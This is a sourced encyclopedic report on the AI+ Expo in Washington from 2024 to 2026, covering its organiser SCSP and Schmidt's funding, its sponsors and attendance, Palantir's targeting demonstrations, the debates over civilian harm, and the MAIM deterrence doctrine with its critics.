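# The AI+ Expo for National Competitiveness in Washington, 2024 to 2026

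## Who runs the expo and how it works

The AI+ Expo is an annual conference and trade show on artificial intelligence at the Walter E. Washington Convention Center in Washington, D.C. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit in Arlington, Virginia, has held it three times, in May 2024, June 2025 and May 2026. Companies, government agencies and universities show their work in a large exhibition hall, and officials, executives and researchers speak on stages around it. SCSP also runs a smaller forum on national security, the Exchange, alongside the expo. In 2024 SCSP called the event the "AI Expo for National Competitiveness", which still describes its purpose of keeping the United States and its allies ahead in technology, especially ahead of China.

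### From a federal commission to a family foundation

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up in 2018 to advise it and the President. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, chaired the commission. AI Today (2025), a magazine issue about SCSP that reads as promotion for it, lists Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, among the other members. The commission delivered a 756-page final report in March 2021 and closed that October.

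The team wanted to continue, and according to AI Today, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger suggested that Schmidt revive the format of the Special Studies Project to address AI and the threat from China. Nelson Rockefeller had launched that project in 1956 with Kissinger in charge, and experts from business, the military and universities wrote its reports on the country's main problems. Schmidt announced the new project on 5 October 2021 in SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021). Its board had four former officials and lawmakers: Robert Work, Michèle Flournoy, Nadia Schadlow and Mac Thornberry. Work had helped to lead NSCAI, and Thornberry, as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had first called Schmidt about the commission.

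Most of SCSP's staff also came from NSCAI. The SCSP team page has short biographies of 23 staff members, and 14 of them mention a post at NSCAI, including those of the chief operating officer, the chief of staff and the legal director. The organisation behind the expo is therefore close to the old commission under private ownership, with a wider remit. SCSP says it aims to make sure that America can "win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". This is race framing, which presents AI chiefly as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win.

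Ylli Bajraktari, who runs SCSP day to day, comes from the Pentagon rather than the technology industry. He joined the Defense Department in 2010 and was country director for Afghanistan and later India. He was also special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and held several posts under Work, who was then deputy secretary of defense. After serving as chief of staff to H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in the first Trump administration, he became NSCAI's executive director. In making his case for the expo, he told Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, that "Washington is not a tech city" but is where people make technology policy.

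Schmidt remains SCSP's chair and, Goldman reported, its major funder. Amanda Miller reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine that he committed his own money at the start. In its launch announcement, SCSP described itself as a subsidiary of the "Schmidt Innovation Fund". This is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the family's private foundation, which held about $1.7 billion at the end of 2021.

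Tax filings from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation support this. Its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* (2022), which covers 2021, lists the "Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project" among the fund's four largest direct charitable activities, which are projects a foundation carries out itself rather than grants it makes to others. The project cost $2,046,073 in 2021, a year in which SCSP had existed publicly for about three months. The return also lists Bajraktari among the fund's officers and managers, as chief executive of the project. ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation* shows that he was still listed in the return for 2024, the year of the first expo, and that the fund paid SCSP's executive vice president about $419,000 that year.

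SCSP has described its legal form inconsistently. In its 2021 footer, it described itself as a private foundation in its own right, but the cookie notice on a later SCSP page gives the name "The Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project, LLC". The tax returns are more consistent with a company inside the foundation. SCSP's press releases use the phrase "non-partisan, non-profit", which is fair, since its board members have served administrations of both parties, but omits that SCSP is also the work of one family's foundation.

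### Ash Carter and the Exchange

When SCSP (2024) announced the first expo, it named smaller forerunners: its Global Emerging Technology Summits of 2022 and 2023, and the first Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security, in May 2023.

Ash Carter was a theoretical physicist who served as the 25th US secretary of defense. According to SCSP's tribute to him on *The Xchange*, he was the first defense secretary in more than 20 years to visit Silicon Valley. He set up three bodies to bring commercial technology and habits into the Pentagon: the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service. Schmidt had a personal reason to honour Carter, who put him on the Defense Innovation Board in 2016. Schmidt chaired the board, and has said that this post and the NSCAI chairmanship led him to found SCSP. Carter's widow, Stephanie Carter, has hosted the forum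 with SCSP.

The first Exchange took place on 9 May 2023. O'Brien's Air Force report, *DAF senior leaders offer dialogue on defense innovation amid strategic competition*, describes a panel that Bajraktari moderated. The panellists were his chairman, Schmidt; his board member, Flournoy; his former boss, McMaster; and General Charles Q. Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff. They mainly discussed the "valley of death", the gap between a working invention and a product that the armed forces buy and use. Brown complained that there were few processes for getting good ideas across it. He was also the panel's sceptic about AI, saying that "too often, you'll see 'AI' on a bunch of PowerPoint slides" as a cure for everything that nobody in the room fully understands. A trade show where vendors meet buyers is one way to address the gap, and SCSP opened one next door a year later.

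The numbering of the Exchanges can be confusing because SCSP has held more than one a year. It counted the May 2024 forum as the second and called the June 2025 one "fourth in a series". Bajraktari called the May 2026 one the sixth. The fifth was probably an Exchange on autonomous systems that SCSP advertised after June 2025. The third would then have taken place between May 2024 and June 2025. SCSP still used Carter's name for the 2025 forum, on a page headed *The Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation & National Security*, but by 2026 it mostly wrote "the Exchange".

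### An open hall and a small forum

Entry to the show floor was free in 2024 and 2025. Goldman saw queues around the block in 2025 and described the event as "a kind of AI county fair". SCSP says the expo is "for everyone" and lists students and investors alongside policymakers. Visitors register and collect a badge to enter. The expo has booths, open stages, workshops, recruiters, and sessions that partner organisations run in side rooms. Some extras cost money. In 2026 SCSP sold tickets for a reception at the Waldorf Astoria on the evening before the hall opened.

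The Exchange is smaller, and by SCSP's count the first five drew a little over 400 people each on average. SCSP's *Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security Convenes Prominent Public-Sector Leaders* (2024) lists 19 speakers. Fifteen were serving officials or officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the government's advanced research agencies. SCSP's agenda for May 2026 has a single stage and 14 sessions, most of them 20 to 40 minutes long. The hosts, either SCSP staff or Stephanie Carter, moderate seven of the sessions, and reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* moderate two others.

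Senior officers give exhibitors a reason to come, and the officers get to see products and meet job-seekers they would not find at a closed seminar.

### Who pays

Visitors to the hall have paid nothing, so the money must come from sponsors, exhibitors and SCSP, whose own funding ultimately comes from the Schmidt foundation. Palantir, the data-analysis company, was lead sponsor in 2024. For 2026, SCSP (2026) welcomed back Exiger, which sells supply-chain software. Two days later it welcomed back Rhombus Power, whose software makes forecasts for the military, and on 5 May it announced Google's return.

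Executives from sponsors also speak at the expo. Two weeks before the third expo, *The Countdown is On* (Bajraktari, 2026) listed the chief executives of Exiger, Rhombus Power and Google's public-sector business among the speakers to look out for. This does not prove that sponsorship buys a speaking slot. Google would be an obvious guest at any AI conference, though Exiger and Rhombus Power are less obvious choices.

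SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027* lists a 5×10-foot start-up booth at $2,200, or $44 a square foot. A 10×10 booth starts at $5,500 and a 10×20 at $11,000, both $55 a square foot. A 20×20 costs $23,000 ($57.50 a square foot), and the largest, 30×30, costs $50,500 (about $56). Larger booths are therefore no cheaper per square foot than a 10×10. Start-ups pay a fifth less per square foot than the buyer of a 10×10. SCSP advertised early-bird rates until 1 November 2026 and higher prices after that.

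If 200 exhibitors each took a 10×10 booth, SCSP would collect $1.1 million in booth fees. The actual amount depends on the mix of booth sizes, and sponsorships bring in more. The Schmidt foundation reported spending $313 million in 2024, so it has little need for the expo to make a profit.

In return, SCSP promises exhibitors access to "over 18,000+ key decision makers". Exhibitors can pay more to have their name displayed in busy areas, hold their own side event, or get help building relationships with what SCSP calls "a highly engaged audience". The 18,000 figure overstates the number of decision makers, because the same prospectus later gives it as the number of registered attendees, including students. Exhibitors who sell to the Pentagon will meet Pentagon buyers at the expo, but many other attendees are undergraduates.

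### How many people come

No independent count of the crowd supports any of the published figures, which measure different things. On the opening day in 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported SCSP's figure of more than 11,000 registrations. *AI Expo 2025 Showcases Emerging Technology* (Smith, 2025), a promotional release built around remarks by Bajraktari, gives "more than 15,000 attendees" for 2025. Before the 2026 expo, Bajraktari offered exhibitors a forecast audience of "over 20,000 leaders", and George Washington University repeated the forecast in its events calendar.

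| Edition | Dates | Size of crowd | Speakers | Exhibitors | Leading sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7–8 May (two days) | 11,000+ registrations; SCSP's figure, in The Washington Times | "Hundreds"; The Washington Times | 150+; The Washington Times | Palantir; SCSP |
| 2025 | 2–4 June (three days) | 15,000+ attendance, as claimed by the promoter; Smith | | 160+; Smith | |
| 2026 | 7–9 May (three days) | 20,000+ forecast; Bajraktari | | | Google, Exiger and Rhombus Power, rank not given; SCSP |
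| 2027 (plan) | 24–25 May (two days) | 18,000+ registrations, as advertised; SCSP | 600+ forecast; SCSP | 200+ forecast; SCSP | |

SCSP does not say which year its figure of 18,000 refers to. The figure appears under "what to expect" in 2027, beside photographs from 2026. If it is the total for 2026, the third expo fell short of its forecast even in registrations, which usually run well ahead of attendance at a free event. If it is a target for 2027, SCSP now expects fewer people than it forecast for 2026. Growth since 2024 is likely on either reading, but the figures support no more than a rise from 11,000 to 18,000 registrations.

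For 2027, SCSP also plans to add floor space, with an expanded Hall C and a larger pavilion for start-ups, but to cut the expo from three days to two. The planned dates are a Monday and a Tuesday, which leaves out the Saturday that SCSP kept for families and students in 2026.

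## The first expo, May 2024: the technology industry's return to defense work

Palantir sells software that combines an organisation's scattered data, and armed forces use it to plan operations and choose targets. The company signed on as the expo's lead sponsor in February 2024. When the hall opened on Tuesday 7 May, its staff were giving demonstrations in the middle of the floor under a large sign reading "To Empower Warfighters", according to The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024). Google and Microsoft had joined as sponsors in April, according to SCSP's *Microsoft, Google Join as Sponsors for First-Ever AI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024). Google's presence was more surprising than Microsoft's, because six years earlier its employees had pushed it out of the Pentagon's best-known AI project and Palantir had taken its place.

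### Who came

SCSP's *Exhibitors from the 2024 AI Expo* lists Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen Hamilton and the drone maker Skydio alongside Google, Microsoft, Meta and the online-course company Coursera. The government's exhibitors included the Army, the Air Force, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the agency that runs the country's spy satellites, as well as the Internal Revenue Service and the Copyright Office. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a small booth, and its research director spoke by video link, according to *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China* (Poulson, 2024). This hostile account also has the fullest quotations from the stages. OpenAI and Anthropic sent speakers but are not on the exhibitor list.

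The exhibitor list includes thirteen of the Energy Department's laboratories. Ten laboratories shared one of the largest booths, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Transformational capabilities demonstrated by Sandia at AI Expo*, and Senator Martin Heinrich tried on Sandia's extended-reality system there. Staff from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee showed how AI could connect instruments into automated "smart labs". The hall had a fair amount of civilian science like this, including exhibits by three companies trying to build fusion reactors.

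Counts of the speakers range from ORNL's "over 350" to 440 in a promotional text from NewsUSA (2024). The NewsUSA text lists national security adviser Jake Sullivan and commerce secretary Gina Raimondo among the speakers. General Charles Q. Brown, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer also attended. Poulson counted ten members of Congress.

The most senior of the ten was Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, who returned on the second day after a fire emergency stopped his first appearance. In Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024), a transcript of the session, he called AI "the most important technological race of our time" and warned that China could get ahead. He said innovation was his "North Star" and guardrails must not stand in its way. But he also gave exhibitors a self-interested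 reason to want some guardrails, warning that if people decided AI was unfair, would throw millions out of work, or might end in catastrophe, "the whole enterprise could be squashed". When Haddad suggested that there was too much talk of doomsday, he disagreed, saying that fears grow when nobody discusses them.

Schumer also mentioned a bipartisan consensus on spending $32 billion on research. A week later his working group published its roadmap for AI legislation, which took the figure from the 2021 report of NSCAI, the commission Schmidt had chaired. The Washington Times (2024) noted that Congress had ignored the recommendation until then. The paper also reported that Senator Todd Young, one of the group's four members, had told the expo audience not to expect a big regulatory bill "in the really near term".

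### Project Maven and the end of a debate

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with software that labelled drone footage. Google was an early partner. In April 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a letter saying "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned, and The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics had signed their own letter. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it announced principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work (Kelleher, 2018).

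Palantir has been Maven's main industry partner ever since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and its contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025. The deputy defense secretary said in a letter of 9 March 2026 that Palantir's Maven system would become a programme of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Every American regional command was already using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

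Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, brought up Maven on the main stage on the second day of the expo. He had spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley before joining the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, according to a Hoover Institution biography. (Poulson credits that center with leading Maven, but a speaker in CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* placed the project under the Pentagon's intelligence office and later the geospatial agency.) Mulchandani called Maven "the seminal event" in Silicon Valley's reluctance to work with Washington, but added, "I think that debate's over." He said the wars in Ukraine and Israel had persuaded most of the Valley that national defense, economic defense and technology were now one thing. About an hour later Michèle Flournoy, the SCSP board member, said much the same about the intelligence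 agencies, whose relations with technology companies had soured in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's mass surveillance.

Mulchandani was mostly right about the companies, and the sponsor list was decent evidence for his view, but some of their employees still objected. In the month before the expo, Google fired more than 50 workers who had protested against Project Nimbus, the cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. The firings show both management's commitment to the work and continued opposition among staff. The companies did not all stay aligned with the Pentagon, either. By March 2026 Anthropic was feuding with it in public, and the dispute also threatened Palantir's business, according to Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*.

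### Trading staff with the government

On the second morning, policy executives from Google's public-sector business, OpenAI and Anthropic sat on a panel about moving people in and out of government. All three had worked in government. Anna Makanju of OpenAI had been a national security adviser, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic had advised two deputy secretaries of state, William Burns and Antony Blinken.

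Joshua Marcuse of Google had run the staff of the Defense Innovation Board when Schmidt chaired it. After the Maven protests, he led the drafting of five ethical principles for the military's use of AI. Google's cloud business hired him in mid-2020. According to Poulson, Marcuse told the audience that Google Public Sector had grown from about 200 employees to 1,000, that a Marine lieutenant colonel would join it that summer for a year, and that a Google engineer had just spent four months with the Air Force.

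Marcuse argued that "it takes a really savvy customer to buy the right products", so the industry should educate its customers. He was partly right, since a Pentagon office that can't tell a good language model from a bad one will waste money, and few officers have ever built one. But Google would be teaching a buyer how to choose between Google and its competitors, and the officer who spends a year there goes back to an organisation that Google sells to. The panel does not seem to have spent much time on this problem. The executives joked about which cabinet posts they would like, and Poulson heard few questions about conflicts of interest in the two days.

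### "America's own military-civil fusion fair"

The Wire China's headline borrowed a Chinese policy term, military-civil fusion. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* defines this as Beijing's policy of encouraging its armed forces and state-owned arms makers to work more closely with the civilian sector, so that the military modernises faster. The Georgetown University study covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. American officials have worried for years that military-civil fusion puts China's technology companies at the service of the state. The expo does look like an imitation of the policy, since it gathers generals and software companies in one hall to catch up with or outrun China.

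Mulchandani's remarks to the Exchange answered the comparison, though he was addressing a different question. "For every Facebook", he said, there were 399 companies that failed. He compared American start-ups to a million monkeys at typewriters, one of which will produce Shakespeare, though nobody can pick it in advance. On this view, states that choose winners can copy proven technology quickly but struggle to lead. Breaking Defense's *Should the US tame the 'million monkeys' of innovative startups* (2024) reported the responses of two specialists, neither of whom fully accepted this picture of China. Dean Cheng of the US Institute of Peace said that China was "not a straightforward command economy". Matthew Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Beijing had not picked Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu, and that China's technology sector had grown up "super chaotic, super competitive". He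 thought American export controls had partly pushed Beijing into choosing which companies to back, by making chips scarce.

So the two systems differ less in who picks the winners than Mulchandani thought. A clearer difference is that an American company can refuse defense work, as Google did in 2018. The expo's sponsors still had that freedom in 2024 but had stopped using it.

Most speakers assumed that America was comfortably ahead of China in AI. The Wire China reported a year later that they had put China up to three years behind, and that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said "there is no tech scene in China". Hardly anyone repeated such claims at the second expo.

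### Karp, Milley, Cohen and Schmidt

Karp was also the loudest voice on the main panel, which Andrew Ross Sorkin of CNBC moderated on the first morning. Karp sat with CIA deputy director David Cohen, retired general and former Joint Chiefs chairman Mark Milley, and Schmidt. Karp said that Milley had fought "just to get Palantir implemented" in the military, and Milley agreed. Karp also boasted that he had "humiliated Google when they walked away from Maven", and he called Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, an ally.

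Karp first argued that visible strength deters war: "If you don't want war, you have to be strong." He told Friden and Griffin (2024), in the Fox News report *How artificial intelligence is reshaping modern warfare*, that the way to prevent war with China was to build software-driven weapons that terrify America's adversaries. He wanted rules to come later, saying "We have to dominate and then set a rule of law". He cited the atomic bomb as a precedent, but it is a poor one, since the American monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949, and the main treaties limiting nuclear weapons came from the 1960s on, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal too.

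He then turned to the students protesting against Israel's war in Gaza. Police had arrested 109 of them at Columbia University the week before. If deterrence depends on what an enemy believes about Western resolve, protest at home is a military matter. "Why would Hamas ever give up?" Karp asked. "They have you marching for them." He argued that the campuses mattered because if his side lost the argument there, "we will not be able to deploy any army in the West". By this logic, the peace activists were prolonging the war. He called them "an infection inside of our society", and told Fox Business the same day that they followed "a new form of pagan religion".

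The first half of this argument is ordinary deterrence theory. The second half needs evidence that Hamas based its decisions on what happened on American campuses, and reporters recorded none from Karp. The argument would also count against every large antiwar protest, even when the war was unwise, because any such protest would weaken deterrence in the same way. Karp has a commercial interest in the strength he was recommending, which is relevant but doesn't refute his argument.

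Milley defended Israel by pointing to the civilians killed in America's own wars. "Before we all get self-righteous", he said, Americans should remember the innocent people their forces had killed in Mosul and Raqqa, two cities taken from the Islamic State in 2017, and the 69 Japanese cities destroyed in the Second World War besides Hiroshima and Nagasaki. "We slaughtered people in massive numbers", he said. He also calculated that, adjusted for population, the 1,200 deaths in Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 were equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 American deaths. Poulson recalculated the figure as about 41,800. By the same method, Gaza's reported deaths were equivalent to roughly 5.8 million American deaths.

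Poulson thought Milley was justifying war crimes. Breaking Defense's *Can tech reduce civilian deaths in conflict?* (2024) instead presented him as the panel's pessimist and its only combat veteran, who said that the public's most dangerous misconception was "the idea that war is antiseptic". Both readings fit his words. The precedents he cited show that the United States has killed civilians on a huge scale, which he plainly thought terrible, but not that it was right to do so. A listener could as easily take them as a reason to hold Israel to a higher standard than America had met.

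Karp and Milley disagreed about whether technology could reduce civilian deaths. Karp said that keeping them to a minimum "is a tech problem". Milley expected future wars to be fought in dense cities, where civilian losses would be high however good the weapons were. Cohen partly agreed with Karp. He saw a trend towards precision in Ukraine, though he admitted that the evidence came mostly from open country. He also warned that technology could never fully protect people, and GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA* (2024) led with his call for "a little bit of humility" about what it can do.

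Schmidt thought that a human could lawfully send an autonomous weapon into a "bounded and precise area" to look for certain kinds of target, and that this would work "until war speeds up". He said "we don't have good answers" for the compression of time. Breaking Defense gave the example that Karp most needed to address. Sceptics inside the Israeli military had told reporters that commanders set their AI targeting systems so loosely, and left so little time for checks, that the systems enabled indiscriminate bombing. If that is right, the number of dead depends on the thresholds that commanders choose, however precise the software is.

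### The Gaia demonstration

Palantir demonstrated Gaia, its mapping platform, on the show floor, and Caroline Haskins described the demonstration in the Guardian that month. A user nominates a target on the map, and Gaia marks civilian sites such as hospitals and schools. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then summarizes the information about those sites, and the user decides what to do. The software informs the decision, but the soldier using it remains responsible. That soldier may be judging a strike from the model's summary, which can leave things out.

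The Wire China described the same product with a different map. A former submarine officer was using it to show an alarming scenario in the waters around Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast.

Shannon Clark of Palantir, a former intelligence analyst, showed Fox News four more demonstrations. One product, Maverick, lists and ranks targets and proposes what to use against each. Another used a tip from South Korean intelligence to pick out a suspect cargo ship in crowded sea lanes. Clark said that jobs that once took days or weeks now took minutes, but that humans still made the key decisions and the software only sped up the steps before them. Faster preparation could in principle give an officer longer to think. It could also give the officer many more targets to approve in a day, which is closer to what the Israeli sceptics described.

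### The critics, the Red Cross and Palantir's answer

Haskins and Poulson both objected that the expo treated the killing of civilians as a product design problem while its main speakers defended the war in Gaza. Palantir's junior staff gave presentations on "Civilian Harm Mitigation" on both days. But according to Poulson, when someone asked a manager how another Palantir system, which matches weapons to targets, accounted for civilian harm, the staff took the demonstration off the screen.

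Several other reporters attended, including some from Fox News, The Washington Times and The Wire China, though Haskins wrote that she knew of only one. Most came for the products or the speeches, and Breaking Defense was the only trade publication to press the question of Gaza at any length.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had a booth in the same hall. A year earlier its president had called on governments to set "clear and binding" limits on autonomous weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The application of generative AI to warfare raises human rights concerns*. Poulson reported that the organisation declined to respond directly to Karp and Milley at the expo. This was consistent with its practice of staying neutral in public so that warring parties will let it in.

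About two hours after Karp and Milley spoke, the congressionally funded National Endowment for Democracy held a panel on a democratic approach to digital technology. Poulson had expected more from this panel. He asked the panellists what they thought of the two men's defense of supplying allied militaries despite mass civilian deaths. Moira Whelan of the National Democratic Institute said only that she normally disagreed with technology companies and liked being free to tell them so. Jared Ford of the International Republican Institute did not comment.

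Palantir told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that companies whose technology is involved in the use of force, "especially lethal use of force", bear a responsibility of their own. Palantir's head of government communications approached Poulson at the booth but would not discuss what the company supplied to Israel. Poulson had also asked the democracy panel whether companies like Palantir should have to disclose such support. The closest answer came from Krzysztof Izdebski of Poland's Stefan Batory Foundation, who said contracts should be transparent "to the greatest extent, maybe not to the maximal extent".

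## The second expo, June 2025: Schmidt's argument about the AI race, and the protests against it

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine destroyed strategic bombers on Russian air bases with small, cheap drones. The second AI+ Expo opened in Washington the next morning, and military leaders speaking there repeatedly brought up the attack. Palantir returned as a sponsor, and SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025) announced four new sponsors: a consultancy, an advocacy group, a maker of software for programmers and a chip designer. In the same release, Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who ran Palantir's defense business, said that the United States and China were "locked in an AI arms race" and that the task was to "win this race and prevent World War III".

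ACTION (2025), a research institute that shared the National Science Foundation's booth, reported 275 speakers. This was fewer than the counts for 2024, although the 2025 expo was a day longer.

### Cheap drones and slow budgets

SCSP lists sessions at the June Exchange with Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific; Navy secretary John Phelan; and Doug Beck, director of the Defense Innovation Unit. Army secretary Dan Driscoll shared a session with General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff.

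George said of the Ukrainian attack, "Look at how cheap those systems were compared to what they took out", according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. Army is already taking lessons from Ukraine’s drone attack* (2025). The Pentagon plans its spending five years ahead and favours large programmes of record. George dismissed this as "just old thinking", because a drone can be obsolete by the time soldiers receive it. One Army unit had just taken close to 400 drones to a training exercise in Louisiana, where the previous high was a little over 200. George wanted to keep replacing the drones. He complained that "everybody wants us to buy the same drone for the next 25 years", according to the Department of Defense's *Service Leaders Talk Emerging Technologies at AI Expo* (2025). Driscoll said the Army had cut $3 billion from its own plans so that it could pay for new equipment.

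This was good for the start-ups at the expo, which can seldom afford to wait for a five-year budget to end, but it also meant that the next year's order might go to another company.

On Tuesday Joseph Dunford, a retired general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, discussed the future of war. According to *Code Pink disrupts former Google CEO's interview at his DC AI expo* (Poulson, 2025), Dunford thought the United States would probably go to war with Iran, alongside Israel, in the next "30 to 60 to 90 days". American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites less than three weeks later. Schmidt followed Dunford in the same room and discussed a different kind of preventive attack.

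### Schmidt's six-month gap

According to Goldman, Schmidt asked the audience to imagine a rival about six months behind the United States in AI. He expected AI progress to accelerate so steeply beyond a certain level that the country behind could never catch up, whereas in most contests a six-month gap would be fairly stable. Seeing this coming, that country would have to consider bombing its opponent's data centers while it still could.

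The acceleration would come from AI systems that do AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagined 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, they wrote, a decade of AI development could fit into a year. At that rate, a country that automated its research six months before its rival would use that lead to make progress that would previously have taken five years.

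The rival could then automate its own research, though, and if the same methods worked it would still be six months behind, although the gap in ability would be much larger. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to do something irreversible. Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind things like a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, or a missile shield good enough to cancel its nuclear deterrent. So Schmidt's argument depends both on how quickly the software improves and on how quickly the leader can turn it into working weapons, and factories and testing ranges may not speed up tenfold.

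A rival can be frightened by this without being sure of any of it, and that part of Schmidt's argument is hard to dismiss.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Schmidt's co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their answer to the problem was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, the expectation that rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds should deter a state from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work.

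The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers would then secretly interfere with the model's training so that it performs worse than expected. If that failed, open cyberattacks would hit the data centers' cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and then wider hostilities. On stage, Schmidt skipped the earlier steps and talked about bombing, which is "likely unnecessary" according to the paper.

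Hendrycks and colleagues believed that MAIM already described the situation between the United States and China, because neither could protect its data centers. Building a data center underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They wanted states to agree not to build underground, much as Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. They also proposed building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody would attack one that only runs consumer chatbots.

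The doctrine is surprising from the chairman of an organisation that wants America to "win". The paper rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, on the grounds that China would not wait for it to finish. But it favours milder competition, including more American production of chips and drones. Schmidt could therefore urge exhibitors to outdo China in drones and still think it reckless for either country to seek total dominance. Gallagher did not make this distinction when he talked of winning an arms race.

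Goldman traced the doctrine to *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. This is probably a mistake, since the abstract of the 2025 paper includes the words "We introduce the concept". In a talk that touched on the book, Schmidt complained that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward", according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, named international agreements among the book's main themes, and Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* focused on the uncertainty that AI brings to the balance of power. The book seems to have described the problem, and MAIM was proposed four years later as one answer.

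### Would it work?

The most serious objection is that neither side could tell when to strike. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation raised it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month as the paper they were criticizing. Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that there is no obvious threshold for a strike and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

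In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gave examples of how monitoring could go wrong. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might count chips carefully but miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American officials with a strong model built at comparatively low cost.

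The RAND critics also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. They argued that a country that halts its programme to avoid sabotage bears "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", so it might as well continue and hope not to be attacked.

Hendrycks replied in September with a colleague, Adam Khoja, and without Schmidt or Wang. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. Their proposals for inspections and agreed steps of escalation were meant to reduce that danger. The threshold they named was a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. They expected this stage to last months or years before it produced superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. On the cost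 of halting, they answered that threats could still push a determined rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection.

They were right that the fear would exist without the doctrine. But their threshold is fully automated research, which an outsider would struggle to distinguish from heavily assisted research because both happen inside a company's computers. Inspectors could perhaps tell the difference if states let them in. Until then, both sides would be ready to commit sabotage based on guesses, which seems unlikely to calm anyone.

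Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. But China, unlike Iran, can hit American cities in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls a better precedent. In the early 1960s Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

The underlying practical disagreement is about whether data centers should be easy or hard to destroy. MAIM depends on their staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if they became very resistant to hacking, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr would rather disperse and harden them, so that no one could hope to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. That seems safer for a country that cannot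 verify what its rival is doing, though it would not slow the race.

### An army of drones

Schmidt also described the military he would build if he could start from scratch. "I would have two layers of drones", he said. High-flying drones with powerful cameras would watch everything and share their footage over an AI network. When they found a target, they would immediately send in a bomber drone from the other layer. With enough of these, he thought, "it would be essentially impossible to invade a country by land".

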